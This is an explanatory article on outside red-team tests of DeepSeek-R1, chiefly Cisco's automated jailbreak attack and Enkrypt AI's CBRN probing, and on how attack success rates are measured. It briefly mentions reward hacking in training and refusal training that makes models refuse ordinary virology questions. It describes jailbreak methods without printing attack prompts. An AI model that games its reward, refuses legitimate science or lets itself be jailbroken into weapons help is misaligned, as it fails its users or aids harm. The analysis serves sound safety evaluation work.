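# Outside tests of DeepSeek-R1 for hazardous biological and chemical answers

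## DeepSeek-R1 and how a chatbot is tested for dangerous answers

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Over the next seven weeks, several security firms, the rival AI developer Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal each reported that R1 would give dangerous answers, some of them about biological and chemical weapons. Security specialists group such weapons under the label CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The testers used different requests, methods and definitions of a harmful answer, so comparing their figures takes some knowledge of how such tests work.

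### The release and the first probes

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a score for each attempt shifts the model towards the better ones. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score each attempt by checking the final result. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as the equal of o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI.

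People could use DeepSeek-R1 in three ways. On DeepSeek's website and in its free app, they switched on a "Deep Thinking" mode, according to a translation of the company's Chinese announcement in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. Software developers could send requests from their own programs through an interface called an API, at $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, under a licence that allows commercial use. DeepSeek also published six smaller "distilled" models, made by training other models to imitate R1.

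A week later the app was famous. On Monday 27 January it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, Michigan Public (2025) reported. By midday shares in the chip maker Nvidia had fallen more than 15 percent, a loss of over $500 billion in market value, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). Testers of every sort turned to the model. Meyer (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, described an audit of its accuracy on the news and the discovery of an unprotected company database, both within days. The probes that touched on weapons or other dangerous instructions came out as follows:

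- 27 January 2025: KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), a post by a firm that tracks cybercrime.
- By 30 January: Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose tests Oswal (2025), in *DeepSeek's Rise Shows AI Security Remains a Moving Target*, described.
- 31 January: Enkrypt AI (2025), a seller of AI security software, in a press release.
- By 2 February: the network company Cisco with the University of Pennsylvania, in a joint test that Dyos (2025) covered for Fortune.
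- 5 February: Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei spoke about its test in a podcast interview, Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*.
- By 10 February: The Wall Street Journal, in a story by Schechner (2025) that the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted that day.
- 6 March: Anthropic again, in a submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025).

The Cisco team said it tested R1 because the press had written a great deal about the model's performance and little about its security. Oswal, an executive at Palo Alto Networks, pointed out that a company can often swap one model for another by changing a few lines of code, so a new and cheap model may reach products before anyone has examined it. Commercial interest also played a part. Most of the testers stood to gain from alarming findings, though this doesn't make the findings wrong. KELA's post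 ends by offering a free trial of its testing platform, Oswal's recommends his employer's products, and Anthropic competes directly with DeepSeek.

Which DeepSeek model a tester used also matters. The app's standard model was V3, an earlier DeepSeek system, as Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) noted, so answers in the app came from R1 only when the reasoning mode was on. Unit 42 took its published examples from one of the distilled models and wrote that it had no reason to expect the web-hosted versions to behave differently. The date of a test matters too, because DeepSeek's *Change Log* records a revised version, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025 and a successor, V3.1, on 21 August. Nobody can withdraw the original weights, though, so the early findings still describe a model that people can run.

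### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This stage teaches it the chemistry and biology in that writing but does little to make it refuse to answer requests, which it learns mostly in later training.

For R1, DeepSeek's researchers collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and labelled the responses "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. They used this data to train a safety reward model, a separate program that scores new responses. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set. On safety prompts, R1's reward came from the safety score, which covered the visible reasoning as well as the final answer. This training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the high-scoring response to a plainly harmful request is usually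 a refusal.

R1 did have safety training, but only a modest amount. The final round ran for 1,700 steps, and the researchers used the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They had found that more of this training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. Testing is needed to find out how well the safety training worked, because the step count alone does not show this.

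This process gives the model a learned tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) calls refusal training "brittle" because it emphasizes when to refuse rather than what makes an answer unsafe. It works against openly malicious prompts but can fail when the user hides a harmful purpose inside an innocent-looking question. A jailbreak exploits this weakness by wording or framing a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, and others use a program to generate and revise them. A direct request is the harmful question without a jailbreak. A model that answers direct requests is easier to misuse than one that answers only when jailbroken, because the user needs no skill.

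Developers can add a further barrier outside the model, such as the filter in DeepSeek's own service. That filter is absent when someone runs the downloaded weights.

### From answers to an attack success rate

A test of refusals needs a set of requests, and testers often take theirs from a public collection such as HarmBench, which sorts harmful requests by type of harm. They send each request directly or apply an attack to it, usually a jailbreak, and record the answer. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The result is the attack success rate:

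attack success rate = requests that drew an answer judged harmful ÷ all requests in the test

A high attack success rate means a model is poorly guarded. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 86 percent in Cisco's test, so it blocked about 14 percent of the harmful prompts. Even specialists can misread this measure. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts."

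An invented example shows how much the result depends on the judge. Suppose a chatbot is supposed to refuse all help with baking a lemon cake, and a tester sends it ten differently worded requests for a recipe. The chatbot refuses two. It answers one with "Certainly!" and then a history of the lemon trade. For two others, it explains in general terms what goes into a cake and why it rises. For another two, it gives full instructions, but with the wrong quantities, so the cake would collapse. For the last three, it gives a recipe that works.

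| What the judge requires | Answers counted as harmful | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| The answer is about making the cake | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The answer gives steps to follow | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| The steps would work | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The chatbot and its ten answers are the same in every row. The loosest rule is the easiest to apply, since a program can search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The strictest rule needs a baker or, for weapons, an expert, who cannot try the recipe out. Testers choose a rule according to what they want to know. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research prompts, uses a panel of three judges for its main set. For a smaller set of requests that any model should refuse, it uses simple word-matching, because the only thing to detect there is whether the model refused.

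The success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester makes per request. Cisco defines the rate as the percentage of harmful behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found", which implies that testers could try more than once. If each attempt at the lemon cake has a 30 percent chance of producing a working recipe, and the tester makes five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but the rate nearly triples with the same model and the same judge.

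*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are conceptually comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. The same chatbot could score 80 percent with the loosest lemon-cake judge and 30 percent with the strictest, and comparing those two rates would fail the first condition.

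### Dual-use knowledge

In the example, the tester simply declared lemon cake forbidden. Deciding what to forbid is much harder in biology and chemistry, because a lot of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

*Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development* describes how doctors who examined soldiers killed by mustard gas in the First World War found that their white blood cell counts had dropped sharply. Chemists later made less toxic relatives of the compound, and several, such as cyclophosphamide and melphalan, are cancer drugs today. They bind to DNA and link its strands together so that the cell can no longer copy it, and the cell dies. Anyone who studies cancer treatment has to learn this. In its press release, Enkrypt AI presented R1's detailed explanation of how mustard gas interacts with DNA as "a clear biosecurity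 threat". But explaining what a poison does inside a cell is different from giving instructions for making or using it, and on its own such an explanation is weak evidence of danger.

*RefusalBench* sets stricter criteria for which requests a model ought to refuse. The request must start from high-risk material, explicitly state a harmful aim, and ask for a procedure or something else a person could act on, not just an explanation. It must have no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing, and it must be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that the model should refuse. A question about how mustard gas damages DNA would not meet these criteria.

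Crude refusal training can also make a model refuse ordinary questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compares ordinary virology questions with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that stands in for hazardous biological knowledge. In a plot of the two sets, 43 percent of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions. Standard refusal training made the model refuse both kinds of question where they overlapped. A model could therefore have a very low attack success rate on biology and still be of little use to a virologist.

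### Willingness, accuracy and uplift

An attack success rate directly measures only whether a model will answer harmful questions, which is a test of its safeguards. Much of the coverage of R1 concluded that the model was dangerous simply because it answered.

Testers need to check separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is hard to find elsewhere. KELA asked DeepSeek's chatbot for private details of ten senior OpenAI employees, and the chatbot produced a table of emails, phone numbers and salaries. ChatGPT refused the same request. By a simple count of refusals, this is a clear failure for DeepSeek, but KELA concluded that the details appeared to be false. It is just as easy to overlook whether the information is already public. Unit 42 acknowledged that some of the information its testers obtained, for instance on simple incendiary devices, was "readily available online".

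Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing harm over what they could manage without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only search engines and books. If home bakers succeed nine times in ten with either a cookbook or the chatbot, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot answers every question. A model that gives only public information can still provide some uplift if it saves a person the work of finding and assembling it. Unit 42 made this argument in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek*, writing that poorly restricted models "could lower the barrier to entry for malicious actors". That is plausible, but a list of successful jailbreaks does not measure uplift. For biology, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* ties uplift to how detailed and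 actionable the response is, which is a reason to prefer a judge who looks at content over one who only looks for refusals.

Amodei distinguished R1's lack of safeguards from actual danger more carefully than most headlines did. In the ChinaTalk interview, he described a test of whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is absent from Google and hard to find in textbooks. He harshly criticized R1's lack of safeguards, but said he did not think the models of the day were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might become so later that year or the next. Anthropic took the same position in June 2025, telling the U.S. Congress in written answers that DeepSeek's R1 models frequently complied with harmful requests, including requests about biological weapons, but did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

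## The automated attack by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania

On 31 January 2025, Cisco published a blog post about an automated attack that had drawn answers from R1 to all 50 harmful requests tested. This 100 percent success rate is the best-known figure from the first probes of R1. The researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had acquired the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. They took the requests from HarmBench, so what the figure means depends partly on what that collection contains.

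### What HarmBench contains

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make research on jailbreaks comparable. They had counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with too little overlap to rank the attacks. They used GPT-4 to summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Guided by this summary, they wrote 510 requests by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image.

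Half of the 400 text requests are "standard", each a single self-contained instruction. Another 100 are "contextual" and include a passage of background material. The remaining 100 ask for the text of copyrighted books or song lyrics.

Each request also belongs to one of seven subject categories. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which used HarmBench to test a different model, gives the sizes of six. The seventh consists of the copyright requests.

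| Category | Text requests | Average number in a random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 | 12.5 |
| Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | 67 | 8.4 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 8.1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 65 | 8.1 |
| Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | 56 | 7.0 |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 2.8 |

The chemical and biological category contains 56 of the 400 text requests, or 14 percent. It covers illegal drugs as well as weapons, so fewer than 56 requests are about weapons.

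Mazeika and colleagues removed or rewrote requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as those useful to students and researchers. They also wanted a good share of requests that a search engine could not satisfy. To check this, one team member drew 20 random requests from each of three sets and searched Google for answers, with a 10-minute limit. Google was enough for half of the requests from AdvBench, an older collection, and for none of HarmBench's contextual requests. The team did not report this check for HarmBench's standard requests, but it modelled them on AdvBench and similar sets, so a search engine can probably satisfy many of them too, and answers to those would provide little uplift.

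### How the test worked

According to Cisco, the researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used a program to search for jailbreaks that would make a model answer them. They ran this attack on R1, OpenAI's o1-preview (an early version of o1) and four other well-known models.

The researchers set the "temperature" of every model to 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each token. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which makes the results easier to reproduce. This setting is not inherently safer, although Cisco called it "the most conservative setting". Its main effect on a test like this is to hide rare behaviour. A model that would otherwise comply with a certain prompt one time in ten will normally appear to refuse it every time.

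Software then searched the answers for refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or under a dollar per request, so anyone with a similar program could afford to repeat it.

Repeating the test would be difficult because Cisco left out several details. It did not name the attack, saying only that it went beyond a method the team had presented in 2024 and promising a follow-up post. It also did not say how many attempts were allowed per request, or whether the researchers reached R1 through DeepSeek's own service, through another company's servers or by running the downloaded weights. DeepSeek's filter could have affected the results only in the first case. One reader asked under the post how many parameters the tested model had, a fair question because R1 also has smaller distilled versions.

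Cisco's description of the sample is also puzzling. It wrote that HarmBench has seven categories of harm but that the 50 prompts covered six. A random draw of 50 from all 400 text requests would almost certainly have included some of the 100 about copyright, since the chance of missing them all is less than one in a million. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes such a draw, which contained 13 copyright requests and 8 chemical or biological ones.

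The most likely explanation is that the Cisco team left copyright out. Four days after the post, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the same six researchers, reported a test on 50 of HarmBench's standard requests. The test used HarmBench's own judge and a manual check of every success, and the success rates were 100 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for o1-preview. None of the standard requests are about copyright, which leaves six categories. If the blog post used the same kind of sample, its two counts are both right, and the 400 requests it mentions are the whole of HarmBench.

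### The six success rates

R1 had the highest attack success rate and o1-preview the lowest. SecurityWeek reported rates between 36 and 96 percent for the other four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the four, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest. *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* (Fisher, 2025) gives GPT-4o's rate as 86 percent. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate as 64 percent, but it mistakenly gives Claude the same rate as o1-preview.

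| Model | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

The intervals in the last column follow from the size of the sample. Fifty requests are only a sample of what someone might ask, and a different 50 could have produced a somewhat different rate. A 95 percent interval contains the underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For R1 the calculation is simple. If the attack works on a proportion *p* of all such requests, the chance that it works on 50 out of 50 is *p*⁵⁰. With *p* at 90 percent, this chance is about half a percent, so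 a perfect score would be very surprising. The usual cut-off is 2.5 percent at each end of the interval, which gives a lower bound for *p* of

0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

The test is therefore good evidence that this attack would succeed against R1 on at least 93 percent of similar HarmBench requests. Although the test was small and cheap, an unlucky sample of requests could not plausibly have produced this result if R1 were well guarded.

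The evidence for the ranking at the top of the table is much weaker. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests with R1 and on 48 with Llama. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, and the researchers used the same 50 requests for both, any request that failed on only one model would be equally likely to have failed on either. Two such failures would fall on the same model half the time, so a gap of 50 to 48 would be unremarkable.

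The attack failed on seven requests with GPT-4o but succeeded on all seven with R1. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, a split this one-sided would occur only once in 64 times, as often as seven coin tosses all land the same way. R1 was therefore probably easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o in this test, though perhaps not by much. The gaps between R1 and Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are too large to be due to chance.

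### The chemical and biological requests

Probably only a handful of the 50 requests were about chemical or biological weapons or drugs. A random draw from all 400 text requests would contain seven on average, and usually between three and eleven. If the researchers left out the copyright requests, the number might be closer to nine.

The attack succeeded on every request, including all of the chemical and biological ones, but seven out of seven is much weaker evidence than 50 out of 50. The lower bound on the attack's success rate falls to 0.025^(1/7), or about 59 percent. With nine out of nine, it would be 66 percent. A model that resisted this attack on one in five chemical and biological requests would have about a 21 percent chance of failing all seven.

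The other 43 or so requests are evidence about R1's chemical and biological safeguards only if its safeguards are equally weak in every category, and models often have uneven safeguards. Mazeika and colleagues found that Llama 2 and the GPT models were easiest to attack on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and Starling, two other chatbots, were easiest to attack on chemical and biological requests. In one of the set-ups in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Mistral-Large complied with 72 percent of the misinformation requests and 27 percent of the chemical and biological ones. An overall rate can therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles chemical and biological requests. Academic testers later published HarmBench results for R1 by category, and DeepSeek published a HarmBench score of its own.

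Cisco included a table of results by type of harm, in which R1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o reportedly did equally badly on chemical and biological requests. The attack's success rate against R1 was 100 percent overall, and therefore in every category. If the other two models matched it here, the attack succeeded on every chemical and biological request with all three, and GPT-4o's seven successful defences were all on other subjects. The test had too few requests to establish that the three models are equally weak. But it gives little support to the claim that R1 is unusually willing to help with chemical or biological weapons, since GPT-4o reportedly did no better.

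### What counted as a success

Cisco explained the 100 percent figure by writing that every prompt had obtained "an affirmative answer" from R1, meaning that the model went along with the request. The team did not report whether the answers were correct or mention a chemist or biologist among the people who checked them.

HarmBench deliberately does not require correct answers for most requests. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model does what the request asks or clearly tries to, so computer code with errors can still count, as can a chemistry or biology answer full of mistakes. They chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities, because an incompetent model would otherwise look safe. The rule is stricter than a search for refusals, since it excludes answers that are very short, vague or merely discuss the subject. For copyright requests,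 an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text.

The blog post may not have followed even this rule. Cisco described its automatic step as "refusal detection", and simple versions of this are unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on the same answers. AdvBench's method, which mainly looks for refusals, agreed with the human labels about 70 percent of the time, against 93 percent for HarmBench's own judge. They also tested the judges on random harmless paragraphs, none of which should have counted as a successful attack. AdvBench's method judged only about 28 percent of these correctly, because it tends to count text without a refusal as a success. The people who checked Cisco's results should have caught such mistakes, but Cisco did not say what rule they applied or how often they overruled the software.

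Cisco wrote that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which may overstate the result. The success rate apparently allowed for several attempts at each request, so R1 could have refused some attempts before it complied.

The post also gives no success rate for direct requests. HarmBench includes direct requests as a baseline so that testers can see how a model behaves before anyone attacks it. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether the jailbreaks caused R1 to answer most of the 50 requests or whether it would have answered them anyway.

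### Cheap training and the comparison with o1

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might explain the result, saying they "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it listed were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (in which the model checks its own written reasoning) and distillation.

The researchers did no experiment that could show this. Running the same attack on DeepSeek's V3, from which the company built R1, would be one way to test whether the reasoning training made the model easier to jailbreak. The researchers' published results fit the explanation poorly. OpenAI also trained o1 to reason at length with reinforcement learning, and o1-preview resisted the attack best. The attack nearly always succeeded on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models and came from companies with far larger budgets. Distillation is an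 even less likely cause, because it produced the smaller models and left the large one unchanged.

One reader of the post proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little emphasis on safety. DeepSeek's account of a short final round of safety training is consistent with this. If so, DeepSeek could do more safety work, whereas damage to safeguards from reasoning training would be a problem for every developer of reasoning models.

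How bad R1 looks also depends on which model it is compared with. Cisco grouped R1 with o1-preview as the two reasoning models in the test and cited o1 as the example of a model that blocks most attacks. There is good reason for this pairing, since DeepSeek had presented R1 as the equal of o1, and a company choosing between the two would want to know what it gave up for the lower price. The attack succeeded on 50 requests with R1 and 13 with o1-preview.

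Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed at least partial resistance. Several readers pointed out under the post that Llama had resisted only two of the 50 requests. Fisher observed that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. He added that GPT-4o's maker had more than a million paying business users, who seemed untroubled by the model's 86 percent attack success rate. Llama is also the most natural comparison for anyone worried about open weights, since people can download it too.

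Both comparisons are valid. R1's safeguards were far weaker than those of the best-guarded models of early 2025, but they were not unusually weak for a widely used model.

Filters outside the models may also explain some of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2024 that outsiders could not switch off the filters on the Claude and Gemini versions they tested, so nobody could directly measure the models' own resistance. If this was still true a year later, the Cisco figures for Claude and Gemini reflect each model combined with its filters. The R1 figure may reflect the model alone, depending on how the researchers accessed R1.

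The success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. o1-preview's rate was 26 percent in the blog post and 56 percent in the paper by Sabbaghi and colleagues a few days later. The samples may have differed, but a stronger attack is the more likely reason for a gap of that size. Alex Polyakov, the head of the security company Adversa AI, told Wired that "every model can be broken" with enough effort, a remark quoted in Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. The 26 percent rate therefore measures how often one program succeeded against o1-preview, and a more persistent attacker would have done better.

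Researchers at Cisco have since become more cautious about such figures. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations, and found that the models ranked differently under the two methods. They concluded that a success rate from single prompts alone may be "an insufficient basis" for decisions about safety and security.

Cisco also had a commercial interest in the original result. It sells AI Defense, and it wrote that the test used a method similar to the one in that product. It concluded that businesses should use "third-party guardrails", which it sells, and a finding that a popular new model had no effective defences of its own would help it sell them. The result is more credible than a vendor's claim alone because the test used public requests and involved a university, but nobody outside the team could check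 it exactly without the attack program.

### How the press reported it

Most news articles repeated the main figure correctly but left out the details that qualify it. In Fortune, Dyos described the test as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, or trick questions, but the 50 items were plain harmful requests, and the program had to find the jailbreaks. Capacity Media wrote that DeepSeek "willingly responded" to all the harmful inputs, although the model was under automated attack. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed the 86 percent to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist.

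Articles differed more in how they treated the other models. Tangermann wrote that Llama had "flunked almost as badly" as R1. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers* also reported Llama's 96 percent failure rate, but stressed that no other model had failed as often as DeepSeek. That is true of these 50 requests, but a difference of two requests is too small to show that R1 is more vulnerable than Llama.

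The chemical and biological part of the story changed most in news coverage. In the text of its post, Cisco gave cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and general harm as examples of what it had tested, and did not mention chemistry or biology. It published none of R1's answers, although a reader asked for some harmless examples. Dyos wrote in the article that R1 had provided "recipes for chemical concoctions".

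The phrase probably comes from the HarmBench category's name, since the other harms in the sentence match the remaining five categories, excluding copyright. A recipe is something a person can follow to get a result, but the Cisco team reported only that R1 complied with every request in a category that includes illegal drugs. The team did not say how many of those requests asked for instructions or whether any of the instructions would work.

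## Enkrypt AI's rate of chemical and biological answers

On 31 January 2025, the Boston company Enkrypt AI announced the results of red teaming R1, which means testing it by attacking it as an opponent would. According to the company's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), 13 percent of attacks seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information obtained it. The company put R1's CBRN rate at 3.5 times that of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and at twice that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

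Division gives approximate rates for the other models:

- o1 and Claude 3 Opus: 13 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 3.7 percent, or roughly 4 percent
- GPT-4o: 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 percent

These rates are approximate because Enkrypt AI rounded its multiples loosely. It wrote in one place that R1 was 4.5 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce toxic content, but in the summary it wrote that R1 was four times as toxic. If the multiple of 3.5 stands for anything between 3.25 and 3.75, o1's rate was between 3.3 and 4.2 percent.

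On these figures, R1 withstood 87 percent of the attacks and o1 about 96 percent. R1 therefore failed about 3.5 times as often as o1, though the difference is only nine percentage points. R1's failure rate was also far lower than in Cisco's test, but Cisco used a program that searched for a working jailbreak for each request. Enkrypt AI described its CBRN method in one sentence, saying only that it put "malicious queries" to the model, so many of its attacks may have been direct requests.

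### What the test covered

Enkrypt AI's report defines its CBRN test as a check on whether a model will produce "graduate level Chemical, Biological, and Cybersecurity related content". Unlike the usual definition of CBRN, this one leaves out radiological and nuclear material and includes cybersecurity, so questions about hacking counted towards the 13 percent.

However, Enkrypt AI's press release spelled out the abbreviation in the usual way next to the 3.5 figure, as did Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*. Readers of either had good reason to think the company had tested R1 on nuclear weapons.

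The hacking questions could have changed the result a great deal. In a separate test of malicious code, Enkrypt AI's attacks on R1 succeeded 78 percent of the time, so the model may have answered hacking questions much more often than chemistry questions. If each of the three subjects supplied a third of the CBRN questions, the overall rate of 13 percent is compatible with any chemical and biological rate from zero to 19.5 percent. The rate would be zero if R1 had answered 39 percent of the hacking questions and none of the others, and 19.5 percent if it had answered no hacking questions.

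The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, covers the same three subjects: biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a measure of hazardous knowledge. Enkrypt AI may have taken its questions from WMDP, but it did not say so, and the overlap in subjects doesn't prove it. Someone would have had to rewrite the questions, because the one that Enkrypt AI published is open-ended. The 13 percent also can't be an ordinary WMDP score, because a model that guessed at random among the four choices would get about 25 percent.

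The 13 percent would be less worrying if the questions did resemble those in WMDP. Li and colleagues chose material close to hazardous knowledge and tried to leave out that knowledge. Two additional experts checked every biological and chemical question for sensitive information. The researchers also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tried did about as well on these as on the public ones. WMDP is therefore a reasonable indicator of what a model knows, even though its individual questions should be fairly safe to answer. Li and colleagues add that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed for a weapon.

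Enkrypt AI has since adopted a narrower definition of the CBRN category. Its *Risk Category Catalog*, part of the documentation for its testing software, defines the category as covering ways of making, weaponizing or acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and lists insecure code under a different category. The only CBRN example in the January report would not fit this definition.

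### The mustard gas question

The example is R1's mustard gas answer, which the press release called a biosecurity threat. Biosecurity normally concerns biological agents, but sulfur mustard, the chemical in the gas, is synthetic. The question was how sulfur mustard reacts with particular parts of DNA, and R1 explained this at the level of a toxicology textbook.

The answer describes how mustard gas reacts once it is inside a cell, so it would not help anyone obtain the ingredients, make the gas or purify it. Computer Weekly noted that scientists had studied these reactions for years, but it still called the answer a potential threat.

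Knowing a weapon's effects might be of some use to an attacker. Li and colleagues include how a chemical weapon harms people among the things an attacker needs to understand when deciding how to use it. But the injuries that mustard gas causes have been public knowledge since the First World War, and the details of its reaction with DNA add nothing practical to that.

Enkrypt AI may have chosen a harmless example on purpose, since printing a dangerous answer would have been irresponsible. If so, some of the unpublished answers could be worse. But the examples from its other tests also suggest that it counted answers as harmful rather easily. The report's example of malicious code is a short program that stays in memory after it finishes running under DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. Ordinary software of that period used the same technique. The example of harmful content is a blog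 post about how terrorists recruit. The press release calls this a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations, but the title of R1's post includes "Understanding and Countering the Tactics", and the text describes the recruiters' methods as exploitation.

R1 failed only 13 percent of the time, which is odd if explaining textbook science was enough to fail the test. The most likely reason is that most of the questions were more obviously malicious and R1 refused them. The successful attacks may then include many innocent-looking questions that R1 answered and o1 refused. Those refusals would widen the gap in o1's favour, even though a toxicology student would see them as a fault.

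### How precise the ratio is

Enkrypt AI left out several details that readers would need in order to judge the 13 percent:

- **The number of prompts.** The figure could mean 2 out of 15 or 1,300 out of 10,000.
- **The judge.** The company did not say whether a person or a program assessed the answers, or what rule they applied.
- **The margin of error.** It gave none for the rates or for the multiples.
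- **A severity scale.** A textbook explanation and a working set of instructions would apparently count the same.
- **The access route.** As with Cisco's test, it is unclear whether DeepSeek's filter could have affected the answers.

The report rates R1's CBRN risk as "HIGH", but it gives the same rating for toxicity, where 6.68 percent of attacks succeeded, and for bias, where 83 percent did. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), a web version of the report, grades R1 against a US government list of AI risks. It marks R1 "Highly Vulnerable" on every risk it grades, including environmental impact, which none of the company's five tests covered.

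The number of prompts matters especially for the 3.5 figure, because when counts are small, a slight change in either one can change their ratio a lot. Suppose the company had used 100 prompts per model, with 13 successes against R1 and 4 against o1. Two fewer successes against o1 would have doubled the ratio from 3.25 to 6.5, and two more would have cut it to about 2.2.

A standard formula turns this sensitivity into a 95 percent range. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of successful attacks on the two models, and *n* is the number of prompts put to each, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

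SE = √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

The range then runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it. For 13 out of 100 against 4 out of 100, SE is 0.55 and the multiplier is 2.96, so the range is 3.25 ÷ 2.96 to 3.25 × 2.96, or about 1.1 to 9.6. The table repeats the calculation for a larger test and for GPT-4o. All the sample sizes are invented.

| Models compared | Prompts per model | Successful attacks | Ratio | 95% range |
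|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and o1 | 100 | 13 against 4 | 3.3 | 1.1–9.6 |
| R1 and o1 | 1,000 | 130 against 37 | 3.5 | 2.5–5.0 |
| R1 and GPT-4o | 100 | 13 against 7 | 1.9 | 0.8–4.5 |
| R1 and GPT-4o | 1,000 | 130 against 65 | 2.0 | 1.5–2.7 |

With 1,000 prompts, R1 would clearly have done worse than both o1 and GPT-4o. With 100, it could be anywhere from barely worse than o1 to almost ten times worse, and the test could not establish whether R1 or GPT-4o was more vulnerable.

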